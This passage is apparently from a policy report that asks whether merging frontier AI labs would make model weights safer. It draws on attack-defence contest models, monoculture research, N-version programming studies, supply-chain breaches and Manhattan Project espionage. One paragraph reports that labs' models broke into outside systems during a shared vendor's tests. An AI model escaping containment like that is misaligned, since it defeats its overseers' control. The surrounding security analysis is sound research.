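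The research most favourable to merging assumes that the defender must hold every target and the attacker needs only one. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) found that defenders with many fronts are at a considerable disadvantage and sometimes give up without a fight. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) gives formulas for the attacker's chances. If victory is worth 50 to the attacker and 100 to the defender, and each chooses how much effort to make, the attacker wins 33% of the time when there is one target. With five targets, the defender gives up half the time, and the attacker wins about 84% of the time overall.

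Kovenock and colleagues then had 96 students at Purdue University play the game with four targets. Theory predicted that attackers would spread their effort over all four, but they did so less than a quarter of the time. More than half the time, they attacked one target or none. When the researchers doubled the attacker's prize, attackers spent more and won more often, while defenders spent less. This supports the basic idea behind the provocation objection, but the students' prize for successful defence stayed the same, whereas real labs could get more money as the threat grew.

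### How much harder China could try

If China already spends all it usefully can on stealing from the leading labs, merging them can't lead it to spend much more. Its companies are certainly trying to steal from them, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But that finding doesn't show how much China spends on theft, or how much more it could spend.

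A state could probably put more effort into attacking one larger target. The SL5 Task Force plans for an attack by about 1,000 people, which is less than 1% of the hackers that the FBI's director implied China employs. RAND's scale also separates a state's standard operations from its top-priority ones, so states hold some capacity back. Shortages of elite specialists, undisclosed software flaws and employees willing to spy are more likely to limit an attack than the number of hackers.

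China may not yet need its best teams to break into AI companies. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that the security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employee accounts in July 2026. Stealing model weights would be much harder, but Hacktron used far less than a state's full effort. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, is enough to spy on AI projects at most companies.

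A state that can break in easily has little reason to try harder, so its present effort is a poor guide to how hard it would try against SL5 defences. However, it would also have to try harder against five separate labs that had reached SL5, so only the extra effort caused by merging itself counts against a merger.

China could also attack a merged project harder without spending more. Suppose it already puts 50 units into attacking each of the five labs. After a merger, it could direct all 250 at the project and succeed with probability 71%. Before the merger, its chance of stealing from at least one of the five labs was 1 − (2/7)⁵, or 99.8%, so merging still helps if China needs only one stolen model. Merging helps more if China's five teams would get in one another's way when attacking the same target, since bribing a second administrator may add little once the first is bribed.

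### Criminals and a target that is too hard

Criminals want a profit, so a hard enough target can deter them completely. In the contest formula, an attack is not worthwhile if the defence is larger than the prize. A gang that values a frontier model at 60 units would spend about 15 units attacking a lab with 20 units of defence and succeed 42% of the time, but it would spend nothing attacking a merged project with 100 units of defence.

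*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a campaign that fits this pattern. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. When the attackers met stronger defences, they moved on to easier targets.

These criminals had thousands of other possible victims, but someone who wants a frontier model has only a few. A gang shut out of a merged project might turn to a supplier, a foreign lab or a free model, or buy a copy that someone else stole. Some hackers also enjoy breaking into famous, well-defended systems, a motive that Bier deliberately left out.

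### AI-run attacks and defences

The criminals in the Amazon case had limited skills and used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. AWS concluded that they worked at a scale that would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. But they got in through weak passwords and exposed login pages, and mostly failed when they tried anything harder. AI helped them attack more targets but didn't make them much better at attacking difficult ones.

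AI help with preparation benefits attackers more against several labs than against one project. Suppose an attacker has 50 units of resources and must use 20 to study each target before attacking. The best plan against five labs is to attack only one, with a 60% chance of success, while the chance against a merged project is 23%. If AI reduces preparation to 1 unit per target, the attacker can try all five labs and has an 84% chance of stealing from at least one. The chance against the merged project rises only to 33%. Well-resourced states could already study every frontier lab, so the change would matter most for weaker attackers.

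AI that makes each attack more skilful would reduce the advantage of merging. If AI multiplied the attacker's effort by ten and the defence stayed the same, an attack would succeed 83% of the time against the merged project and 96% of the time against one of the labs. If it multiplied both sides' effort equally, the success rates would stay at their original values.

It is unclear whether AI-run defence would favour the largest defender. A merged project could use its best model to search one set of software for flaws, while five labs would have to search five sets. It could also give every team that model before outsiders could use it. Separate labs have to defend themselves with their own unreleased models or the models their rivals sell. If AI tripled the effort of the attacker and the leading labs but only doubled that of a lab with a weaker model, the attacker's chance of success against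 the weaker lab would rise from 71% to 79%.

A small lab can run many copies of an AI security analyst more easily than it can hire scarce human specialists. That would reduce one of the main benefits of size. The leading labs also have plenty of computing power, so few of them would need to merge to run such tools.

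## Identical and diverse defences

A merged project could search one set of software for flaws instead of five, but any flaw it missed might be present throughout the project. Security specialists have argued for more than twenty years about whether uniform systems are more dangerous than varied ones. The answer depends largely on whether the attacker wants to steal something or stop it from working.

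### The monoculture argument

A monoculture is a group of systems so alike that one flaw exposes them all. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied it to Microsoft Windows, which then ran on nearly all personal computers. Two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another) had recently attacked millions of Windows machines, spreading fast because almost every computer they reached had the same flaws. Backup computers don't help if they run the same software. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted a rule that no operating system could run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

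Their publisher was a trade association that had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust case of the 1990s, though it said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently. They were writing mainly about ordinary computers with untrained users. They accepted that a country can protect a unique and valuable target if it concentrates enough skilled people around it. This is close to the argument for a single AI project.

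The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why common products suffer more attacks: they are more attractive targets, and an infection spreads quickly when most of the machines it reaches run the same product. Five labs with separate networks are too few for an infection to spread this way. The second reason applies better to a merged project with thousands of identical machines on one network.

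Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, later came to doubt the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier on Security, 2010), he pointed out that running two operating systems takes more money and expertise than running one. He thought one system locked down by experts was far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. Two systems also add very little variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato grown in South America, and five labs would not add much more.

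Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, examined the question for the US Air Force, which planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. They held a workshop with 18 speakers in October 2007. The resulting report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), separates three kinds of attack.

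| What the attack exploits | Effect of identical systems | Effect of varied systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in setting up a machine | Safer, because experts can perfect one setup | More dangerous, because some machine is probably set up badly |
| Flaws in the software itself | More dangerous, because one flaw opens every machine | Safer, because each flaw opens only some machines |
| Trust between machines on a network | No protection | More dangerous, because the attacker can enter through whichever machine is weakest |

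The participants believed that attackers most often got in through setup mistakes, but had no data to confirm it. They also noted that a state is unlikely to use a subtle attack while an obvious one still works. If a merged project eliminated its setup mistakes, states would turn to flaws in its software, where uniformity is a weakness.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity. Each computer runs the same program but rearranges it in memory at random. An attack that relies on something being at a particular address then usually crashes the program instead of taking control of it. If there are 256 equally likely arrangements, one attempt has a 0.4% chance of success. An attacker who tries 1,000 machines still has a 98% chance of getting into at least one, although hundreds of crashes would probably alert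 the defenders.

A crash is much better than a theft for a lab guarding its weights, but for a hospital or an air force in combat, a crash may be as bad as a successful attack.

### Stealing one copy or stopping every copy

Each extra security design gives a thief another chance to succeed, because breaking into one lab may be enough. It also makes it harder for a saboteur to stop all frontier development, because that requires disabling every lab.

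How much the number of labs matters depends on how often they fail together. Suppose that each of five labs has a 10% chance of failing to an attack in a given year. Part of that risk comes from a flaw they all share, which an attacker exploits with probability c. The rest comes from each lab's own flaws, with probability s. Then

chance that at least one lab fails = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − s)⁵

chance that all five fail = c + (1 − c)s⁵.

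The table keeps each lab's total risk at 10% and changes how much of it is shared.

| Risk from the shared flaw | At least one lab fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 39% | 1% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first row is the case of independent labs used earlier to calculate the chance of any theft. In the last row, the labs' only weakness is the shared flaw, so an attack succeeds against all of them or none. A merged project with a 10% risk would have the same two figures. Merging therefore matters most when the labs' defences are very different. If they are already alike, merging does little to prevent theft or to make sabotage easier.

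A small shared risk matters much more for sabotage than for theft. Raising it from zero to 1% makes the loss of all five labs a thousand times as likely, while the chance of a theft hardly changes. In the earlier contest between attack and defence, a saboteur had a 0.4% chance of stopping five independent labs. If there were also a 5% chance of stopping them all through a common supplier, the total would be about 5.4%. That is still well below the 33% chance of stopping the merged project, but several labs would be a much less reliable backup than the 0.4% figure suggests.

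Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures*, measured this trade-off using real software flaws. They considered an online service that runs on three servers, each with its own copy of the data and a different version of the Linux operating system. The service keeps running if any one server works, but a thief can get the data from any of them. The table counts flaws from 2012 to 2017 that an attacker could have exploited over a network.

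| Operating system | Flaws that could stop the service | Flaws that could expose its data |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 496 | 336 |
| Red Hat | 354 | 275 |
| Novell | 145 | 99 |
| All three together | 24 | 577 |

Running all three systems gives an attacker far fewer ways to stop the service but far more ways to steal the data. Running Novell alone is the best choice for secrecy. These comparisons count flaws rather than measure the probability of a break-in, and an attacker may need only one flaw. But labs with nearly equal models resemble the three servers, since a thief can get much the same thing from each.

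How much a merged project gains also depends on which defences it adopts. Replacing all three systems with Novell would remove 83% of the flaws that could expose data, while replacing them with Ubuntu would remove only 42%. A merged project that chose its systems for convenience, or because the largest lab already used them, could lose much of the benefit.

### How independently separate systems fail

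Engineers have long hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and a computer accepts the answer that most versions give. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong at once.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this hope. Working alone, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million test cases.

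Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Some students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places. In their first analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities. Keeping teams in separate organisations did not prevent them from making the same mistakes, and it may not prevent AI labs from doing so either.

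Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five AI coding tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The tools produced 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these then failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

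Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that took a majority vote. Much of this gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, since one program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three had made. The Codex programs that passed the first tests had no failures, so using only Codex would have been better than mixing all five tools, though nobody could have known this before running the million cases.

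A larger study supports the same conclusion. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 AI models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Labs that use AI to write their security software may therefore make many of the same mistakes, especially if they use the same model.

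These experiments used small programs, and most of the failures were wrong answers, not security holes. Studies of operating systems are closer to the problem labs face. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) counted the security flaws that 11 operating systems shared between 1994 and 2011.

| Pair of systems | Flaws in common | Share of all flaws in the pair |
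|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 265 | 34% |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 66 | 11% |
| Debian and Ubuntu (both Linux) | 15 | 5% |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 2 | 0.3% |

Systems with a common ancestor shared many flaws because their makers had reused old code, while unrelated systems shared hardly any. Only a few flaws affected four or more systems, and most of these were in widely used network software. Those in the code that manages internet connections could interrupt a system but not expose its data, so in this case the most widely shared flaws were more useful for sabotage than for theft.

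Gorbenko and colleagues thought this count might have missed flaws in the kernel, the core that all Linux systems share. In their own data, Ubuntu and Novell shared almost 45% of their flaws. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018) gives 20.8% for later versions of Ubuntu and Debian, four times the share in the table. Overlap in the records may still overstate the danger, because an attacker may need to write a different attack for each system.

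### What the labs have in common

Frontier labs share cloud companies and contractors, as well as chip makers and open-source libraries. Amazon has rented computing power to both Anthropic and OpenAI since November 2025, and some labs hire the same contractors to prepare training data or test their models. Nobody has published an inventory showing how much of each lab's risk comes from these suppliers.

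A security product that many organisations use can become a weakness they all share. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Computers running macOS or Linux kept working. The crash was an accident and nobody stole anything, but an attacker who controlled such an update could have used it to reach a huge number of organisations at once.

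A breach in the spring of 2026 exposed several AI labs through one contractor. Mercor, a start-up, recruits specialists to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that hackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source software library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. Besides personal data, the hackers may have obtained details of how the labs train their models.

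The attack on LiteLLM had begun with a poisoned security scanner, a tool meant to find dangerous code. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that more than 2,500 organisations were involved. A lab could have inspected its own software carefully and still been exposed, because the poisoned code was in software that its contractor used.

A contractor that works for three labs can hold secrets from all of them. This gives it some of a merged project's appeal to thieves, but it lacks the guards and shielded rooms. Merging the labs would remove this danger only if the project did the contractor's work itself or held the contractor to the project's own security standards. A large project could more easily afford to do the work in-house. As a more important customer, it might also find it easier to impose strict terms.

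The labs also shared a testing company, Irregular. In August, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) connected incidents at three labs to Irregular, and Google later became the fourth. The labs' models had broken into outside systems during Irregular's tests, and the company attributed all the cases to one issue. This was a failure to contain the models, not a theft of their weights. But a shared tester may have access to unusually capable models with some safeguards off, so its mistakes can affect several labs at once.

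Suppliers can be attacked through their own suppliers. Fireworks, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines and reached the machines that way, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Some customers of the software company Notion were also affected. Greig names no frontier lab among the victims, but the case shows how a break-in can pass through several companies.

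None of these incidents is known to have exposed a frontier model's weights. They are evidence that labs can lose training methods and other data at the same time, but weaker evidence that one flaw would expose all the labs' most protected systems. Labs that moved their weights onto isolated networks would depend less on cloud companies and contractors, but just as much on chip makers.

### Variety inside one project

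A single project can still use diverse defences. The SL5 Standard, for example, requires its paired encryption devices to come from different suppliers. *Security Architecture Overview*, a page of the standard, attributes this requirement to the NSA's "Rule of Two". Data goes through both devices in turn, so a spy on the line has to defeat both to read it.

A thief has to get through both of two encryption devices used in series, but needs to break into only one of two labs that have similar models.

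| Arrangement | A thief succeeds if | Work stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs with equivalent models | Either fails | Both fail |
| Two encryption devices on one link | Both fail | Either fails |

Suppose each device has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that lets a spy read the data. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both devices have one is 0.01%. If the devices are identical, it is 1%. If they come from different makers but there is a 0.1% chance of a flaw in something both makers use, such as a standard code library, it is about 0.11%. The second supplier is still very useful, but a small overlap makes the protection about ten times weaker than it appears. Using two devices also makes the link less dependable, because a breakdown of either one interrupts it. If each has a 1% chance of breaking down, the chance of an interruption is about 2%.

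A project can decide where to use each arrangement. It could protect its weights with different kinds of defence, one behind another, and keep few complete copies. A second type of AI chip would let the project continue if someone sabotaged the first, but if both types held the weights, a thief would have another design to attack. The project could reduce that risk by using the second type only for work that doesn't involve its best model.

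Layered defences weaken the claim that a merged project must rely entirely on one design. They are not a special advantage of merging, because separate labs can use them too.

Variety costs money, though *Security Architecture Overview* gives no prices. A second encryption device at each end of a link doubles the number of devices to buy, test and update, and staff must learn two products. Writing a whole program several times is much more expensive. Shape of Code estimates that N independent versions cost around N times as much as one. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software and most would duplicate only the critical parts.

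In the invented budget used earlier, each organisation's fixed security cost was $5 billion. Duplicating a tenth of that would cost a merged project $0.5 billion, and duplicating all of it would cost $5 billion. If the five labs could share nothing, merging would save $20 billion, so the project could duplicate everything and still save $15 billion. If they could share 80% of the fixed cost, merging would save only $4 billion, and full duplication would cost $1 billion more than that.

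AI has made it cheaper to write extra versions of a program, as the 48 programs in the missile experiment show. But if a project used one model to write every version, many of the same mistakes would appear in different versions. For hardware, the main limit on variety is the number of suppliers. The standard calls for variety among suppliers only "where feasible", and a buyer of advanced AI chips has few makers to choose from.

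### Whether labs learn from one another's failures

Labs that use different defences have a chance to find out which works best. If one lab discovers that spies have got past its staff checks, the others can look for the same weakness. A merged project with a single method might not know that a better one existed, although it could have two teams try different methods and hire people to attack both.

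Having more labs also means more failures to learn from. Five independent labs, each with a 10% yearly risk of a successful attack, would together suffer one every two years on average, while a merged project with the same risk would suffer one every ten years. But labs can learn much the same lesson from failed attacks and tests, without the harm of a theft, provided that the lab involved notices the failed attacks and tells the others what it learned.

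Labs have reasons to keep quiet, since admitting a problem can embarrass them, lead to lawsuits and help their rivals. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four labs about the problem in late July 2026. The labs then disclosed it separately, with Google last. As a common supplier, Irregular could warn its customers quickly, but any developer that relied on public announcements had to wait up to seven weeks. In a merged project, one security team could pass on such a warning the same day, unless strict compartments stopped it.

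A warning about an attack is most useful to labs with similar systems, because the same repair will work for all of them. But one attack is also most likely to hit those labs together. The first victim may be able to warn the rest if the attacker moves from lab to lab, but the labs have no time to learn from one another if they are all attacked on the same day.

Even an early warning protects only those who act on it. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Slammer, one of the worms that worried Geer and colleagues, exploited six months later, but many users had not installed it when the worm appeared. A merged project could order every team to install such a patch, whereas separate labs would each decide how soon to interrupt their own research. In either case, fixing the flaw would not recover a model that a thief had already copied.

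## What happened when secrets and dangerous materials were concentrated or spread

Governments have long guarded secrets and dangerous materials, both in one place and in many. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the closest precedent for a single AI project because it brought a whole field of research under one state-guarded organisation. Governments later moved plutonium and smallpox virus to fewer sites. But American weapons makers have stayed separate companies that follow common security rules.

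### The Manhattan Project

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in 1942. It employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). But workers came and went quickly, and Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb before August 1945, four times the peak. At Hanford, where the project made plutonium, about a fifth of the construction workforce turned over every month.

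People who leave a secret programme take what they know with them, so the number who have ever had access matters more than the number who work there now. A lab that keeps 1,000 employees and replaces 15% of them each year will have trusted 1,750 people with its secrets after five years.

The Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* reports that only officials and top scientists knew the project's purpose. When Bill Wilcox asked in a job interview what the work at Oak Ridge would be, the interviewer said only that it was secret. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, security staff listened to telephone calls and read the mail.

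The Manhattan Project's security organisation grew along with the project. The U.S. Army's *CIC Detachment Organized for Manhattan Project, December 18, 1943* describes a small intelligence section that started work in February 1943 and a full counterintelligence detachment that followed in December, when the project was 16 months old. A merged AI project might also operate for some time before it had a full security organisation, although it could start with the labs' existing security teams.

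An official history of the Manhattan Project records over 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorised people, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. These figures count investigations, so they don't show how many secrets reached a foreign government.

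Some of the Manhattan Project's security work succeeded. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, a US Energy Department history, says that no German or Japanese spy got into the project. In 1943 investigators discovered Soviet approaches to physicists at Berkeley. They watched the physicists and, where possible, had them drafted into the army and posted away from sensitive work. In 1944 the project dismissed several people in Chicago whom the FBI suspected of passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

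Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Army security caught no spies at Los Alamos. Historians have now confirmed four there, and a fifth man, George Koval, spied at two of the Manhattan Project's other sites.

| Spy | Job | Main secrets within reach | When US investigators found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist at Los Alamos | Detailed design of the plutonium bomb | By January 1950 |
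| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Parts of the same design | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Parts of the same design | Early 1950s |
| George Koval | Radiation safety officer at Oak Ridge and Dayton | Plant layouts and production methods | 1954 or later |
| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician at Los Alamos | Circuits that set off the bomb | 1955 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, before any of the five confessed or was arrested. The public learned about some of them much later. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) reports that historians confirmed Seborer's spying only in 2019.

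Los Alamos had at most a couple of thousand staff, so four spies in about two years is roughly 0.1% of staff a year. That is ten times the rate assumed earlier for AI labs, and would give a lab of 1,000 people a 63% chance of having at least one spy each year. The true rate would be lower if many more people passed through Los Alamos than worked there at any one time, and higher if some spies remain undiscovered.

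### How the spies got in and what they could reach

Compartments limited some of the spies much more than others. Seborer knew much about the firing circuit but little about the rest of the bomb. Fuchs knew as much as anyone about implosion, the method of squeezing the bomb's plutonium core with explosives, because he played a major part in developing it. He needed to know the design to do his job, so compartments could not have kept it from him.

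Koval's wide access came instead from his job. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family and trained there with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He returned to the United States in 1940 and was spying there when the US Army drafted him. According to a 2021 book review in a CIA journal, the Army sent him to Oak Ridge after no more than a cursory background check. His job was to protect workers from radiation, which gave him a top-secret clearance and let him go anywhere in the huge complex.

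At AI labs, system administrators and the people who test models for dangerous abilities have similarly wide access. A single project would need to vet these staff as carefully as its leading researchers.

Koval's case also supports better government vetting. In 1946 he turned down a permanent job at the Dayton plant, where the peacetime security check would probably have exposed his lies. A clearance that required a serious investigation might have kept him out from the start.

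Most of the spies volunteered for ideological reasons, not money. Many physicists had been communists before the war, and the Soviet Union already had hundreds of American informants. OSTI concludes that the United States could hardly have kept Soviet spies out under these conditions. China seems to have much less ideological appeal to AI researchers than communism had to physicists in the 1930s, so it would probably have to rely more on money and pressure.

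But a single project could itself give employees a motive to leak. Hall, who was 19 when he decided to spy, said in old age that he had been thinking of the balance of power. Wellerstein is suspicious of this explanation because it came so long afterwards. Still, if an AI project seemed likely to give one government lasting dominance, some employees might leak its secrets to prevent that, and they would have less reason to do so at one lab among several.

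The Manhattan Project also depended on its allies' security. A British report on whether a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, almost a year before the Army created the project. Fuchs came to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists. Alan Nunn May, who worked on the allied reactor programme in Canada, visited the project's Chicago laboratory several times and passed on what he learned. A merged AI project run by several countries would also have to trust each partner's vetting.

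### What the stolen secrets saved

OSTI estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one, so without spying the gap would have been at least 61 to 67 months. On these figures, spying removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the American lead.

Historians disagree about how much the spies helped. Gibson, a communications specialist at Los Alamos, writes that they enabled the Soviet success. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to measure, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, says the Soviets could have built it without the spies, but probably more slowly. Two Soviet physicists had already calculated in 1941, before Germany invaded, that a bomb might need only 10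 kilograms of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes.

The intelligence was most useful where the Soviet scientists could not do experiments. They had no plutonium to study, so they learned from Fuchs that some of its atoms split spontaneously, which makes a simple bomb design unworkable. He also described the American plutonium bomb in detail, and the scientists followed its design for the first Soviet bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

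Even with the design in hand, Soviet scientists finished the bomb two years later than their leader, Igor Kurchatov, had first planned. Most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material. By 1951 the Soviet programme involved over 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Soviet scientists also found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. This chance find may therefore have helped almost as much as some of the spying.

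A thief with stolen model weights would have far less left to do than one with a stolen bomb design, because the model is already trained. Stolen algorithmic insights are more like the bomb design, because the thief must still find chips, data and engineers to train a model. The Manhattan Project's record is therefore a better guide to what a rival would gain from stealing a lab's methods than from stealing its model.

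Stolen plans are also harder to trust than a stolen model. When the British report arrived in 1941, Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap, and nothing happened for about a year. Later, Kurchatov had to hide the source of the intelligence from most of his scientists, who thought another Soviet group had done the work. Someone who steals a model can run it to see what it does, although a hidden backdoor would be harder to find.

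### Plutonium and smallpox at fewer sites

Guarding dangerous material has a large fixed cost for each site. One guard post staffed day and night needs 8,760 hours of work a year, or about five people working 1,800 hours each. A site with 20 posts needs about 97 guards, whether its vault holds 50 kilograms of plutonium or 5,000. If each guard cost $150,000 a year (an invented figure), closing one of two such sites would save about $14.6 million a year.

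The US government moved plutonium and highly enriched uranium out of Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, partly for savings of this kind and partly because there were suburbs close to the fence. In a 2008 exercise, a team playing terrorists reached the building that held the plutonium and got hold of a simulated load. In 2012, the government finished removing the material that needed the highest protection, and Livermore kept only smaller quantities for research.

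Concentration did not guarantee good security at the sites that remained. The Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge holds the country's main stock of highly enriched uranium in a storehouse that cost $549 million. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences, reached the storehouse and painted slogans on its wall. The Energy Department's inspector general found that important cameras had been out of order and that guards had grown used to false alarms. The storehouse's thick walls kept the activists out, but lapses at this one site had put the country's largest stock at risk.

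Health officials concentrated smallpox virus for safety as well as security. More than 70 laboratories held it in the mid-1970s, as the disease was disappearing. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died. She worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory, which was almost certainly the source. The World Health Organization was already pressing laboratories to destroy or hand over their stocks, and Parker's death made this more urgent. By 1984 only two laboratories officially held the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia moved its stock to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, in 1994.

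Two official sites are much easier to inspect than 70, and nobody is known to have caught smallpox since Parker's outbreak. But in 2014, workers clearing a storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials labelled as smallpox, two of which contained live virus. Concentration also did not restrain the owners. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after defecting that it had produced smallpox by the ton.

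Concentration protects files less than it protects physical materials. Once the last truckload of plutonium had left Livermore, a thief could no longer steal it there. If five labs gave their model weights to a merged project, each would still have backups until somebody found and deleted them. Guards can also weigh plutonium to check that none is missing, but no such check reveals that a file has been copied, because the original is still there.

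Smallpox falls between the two because its genetic sequence has been public since the 1990s. In 2018 a Canadian team described recreating horsepox, a related virus, largely from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. Locking up smallpox vials helps less when a skilled team can rebuild the virus from published information. Similarly, guarding a model helps less after its developer's training methods have leaked.

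### Weapons makers under common rules

American weapons makers buy parts and engineering work from thousands of smaller firms, at home and abroad, and a spy can look for a design at any of them. In 2016 hackers broke into an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees. They went unnoticed for months and took about 30 gigabytes of data, including material on the F-35 fighter jet. One person managed all the firm's computers, and some of its online services used passwords such as "admin" and "guest".

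The stolen Australian material was unclassified, as was much of what hackers stole from a US Navy contractor in early 2018. Officials told *The Washington Post* that the hackers worked for the Chinese government and took 614 gigabytes, including plans for a new anti-ship missile. The contractor kept the files on an unclassified network, although together they were sensitive enough to justify stronger protection. An AI lab's contractors may hold similar collections of training instructions and test results that individually reveal little.

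Large companies lose secrets too. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to helping hackers steal files about Boeing's C-17 military transport aircraft. In 2011 attackers stole information about login devices from RSA, the company that made them, and used it to try to get into Lockheed Martin's network. Lockheed said it detected the attack and lost no important data. Its size probably helped, because few 50-person firms can afford people to watch for intruders.

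These thefts fit the weakest-lab claim well when several firms hold the same design. But a supplier usually holds only part of a weapon's design, while every frontier lab holds at least one complete model, so a theft from a small AI lab could be worse than a theft from a small parts maker if the lab's model was close to the best.

For a long time, contractors handling sensitive but unclassified information mostly assessed their own security, and their assessments could be far from accurate. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later scored it at −142. In 2025, the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. A common standard for AI labs would have the same weakness if the labs assessed their own security.

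The Department of Defense began adding a security certification requirement to its contracts in November 2025. At Level 2, which covers most of the sensitive work, many firms need an outside assessor to check them against 110 security requirements every three years. Level 3 adds protection against state hackers for a small number of firms. The department published cost estimates with the programme's rules in 2024.

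| Cost | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 outside assessment, for three years | $105,000 | $118,000 |
| Setting up the extra Level 3 protections | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Running those protections, each year | $490,000 | $4.1 million |

The Level 2 figures exclude the cost of the protections because earlier contracts already required them. The remaining cost, for the assessment, is nearly the same for firms of any size. A firm with 20 employees would pay $1,750 per employee each year, and a firm with 20,000 would pay about $2 per employee. Some small firms may give up defence work rather than pay.

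At Level 3, by contrast, larger firms pay about eight times as much as small ones to set up and run the protections, so much of this cost must grow with the size of the firm. This is some of the best available evidence on the affordability claim, and it suggests that merging saves a larger share of the cost of inspections than of the cost of strong defences. The evidence is still rough, because the department was forecasting costs, its two size categories are very broad, and Level 3 falls far short of SL5.

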